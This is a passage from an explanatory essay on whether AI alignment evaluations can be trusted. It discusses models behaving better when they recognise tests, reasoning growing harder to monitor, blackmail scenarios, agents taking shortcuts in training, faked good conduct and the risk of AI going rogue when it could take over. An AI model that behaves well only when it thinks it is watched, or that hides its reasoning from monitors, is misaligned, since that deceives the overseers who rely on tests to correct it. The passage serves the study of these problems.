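A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, will misbehave in 2 per cent of tests if it recognises 80 per cent of them. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, the rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, and its developers will see a fourfold improvement even though its conduct outside tests hasn't changed.

Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team then reduced the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The intervention may have had other effects, so 8 per cent is not necessarily the true rate, but zero was clearly too low. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two released models that Anthropic had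 trained on cases like its tests, which may have helped it to recognise them.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Kutasov and colleagues, like critics of the blackmail test, think Claude was partly continuing a dramatic story. A model that notices it is in a fiction may therefore play the villain instead of the ideal employee.

Testers have had some help from a model's written reasoning, which might include a remark that a situation looked staged. Lindsey warns that this help is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore working on ways to directly monitor what happens inside the model.

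### Whether good conduct would last

Optimists can point out that the best of today's models mostly behave well, although people expected models this capable to cause trouble. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the idea of learned optimisers and now works at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those a typical human would reach, if he had to pick, though he thinks it would be close.

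AI may also help to train its successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a test they hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If progress like this continues, AI could improve the methods for training good conduct as quickly as it improves everything else. Hinton's argument would then apply across generations, because a machine that cared about people would want its successors to care about them too.

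Researchers already knew how to measure the faults in this experiment. An AI with a subtly wrong idea of human welfare could pass that on too, and people might have no test that revealed it. Anthropic also says that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues' work has the same gap, which matters because OpenAI's agents learned to persist and take shortcuts in that kind of training.

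Hubinger himself remains very worried about future systems. One reason for pessimism is that people may lose the ability to judge what a machine is doing. *Returning to ARC* argues that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will fail once people can't recognise it even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that would happen, but different methods might fail at about the same time, possibly before AI is better than humans at most things. A developer who relied on five safeguards would then have much less protection than if the safeguards failed independently.

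Another reason is that no test so far has given a machine a real chance to take over. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely test an AI on these inputs, so they have to train and test it in safe situations and hope that its good conduct carries over to dangerous ones. Carlsmith thinks they can improve their chances by studying how conduct carries over between safe situations, provided that the AI isn't faking good behaviour.

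More tests of the usual kind can't close this gap. If a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 independent tests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 situations of the same kind. But that limit doesn't apply to situations in which nobody could stop the model, because they are of a different kind. Similarly, a person who has never stolen from a shop with cameras may be honest or may just dislike being caught, and we couldn't learn which by watching another thousand visits to the shop.

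The pessimists' argument supports caution more than a prediction of disaster. Machines' conduct has carried over between very different situations before, such as from giving advice to resisting blackmail, and it might also carry over to situations where they have real power. Developers could make the safe tests more informative by training a model to care about people, rewarding it heavily for unrelated tasks, and then checking how it behaves when its awareness of being tested is reduced. If its concern for people disappeared, developers would have little reason to expect such concern to survive in a more capable machine.
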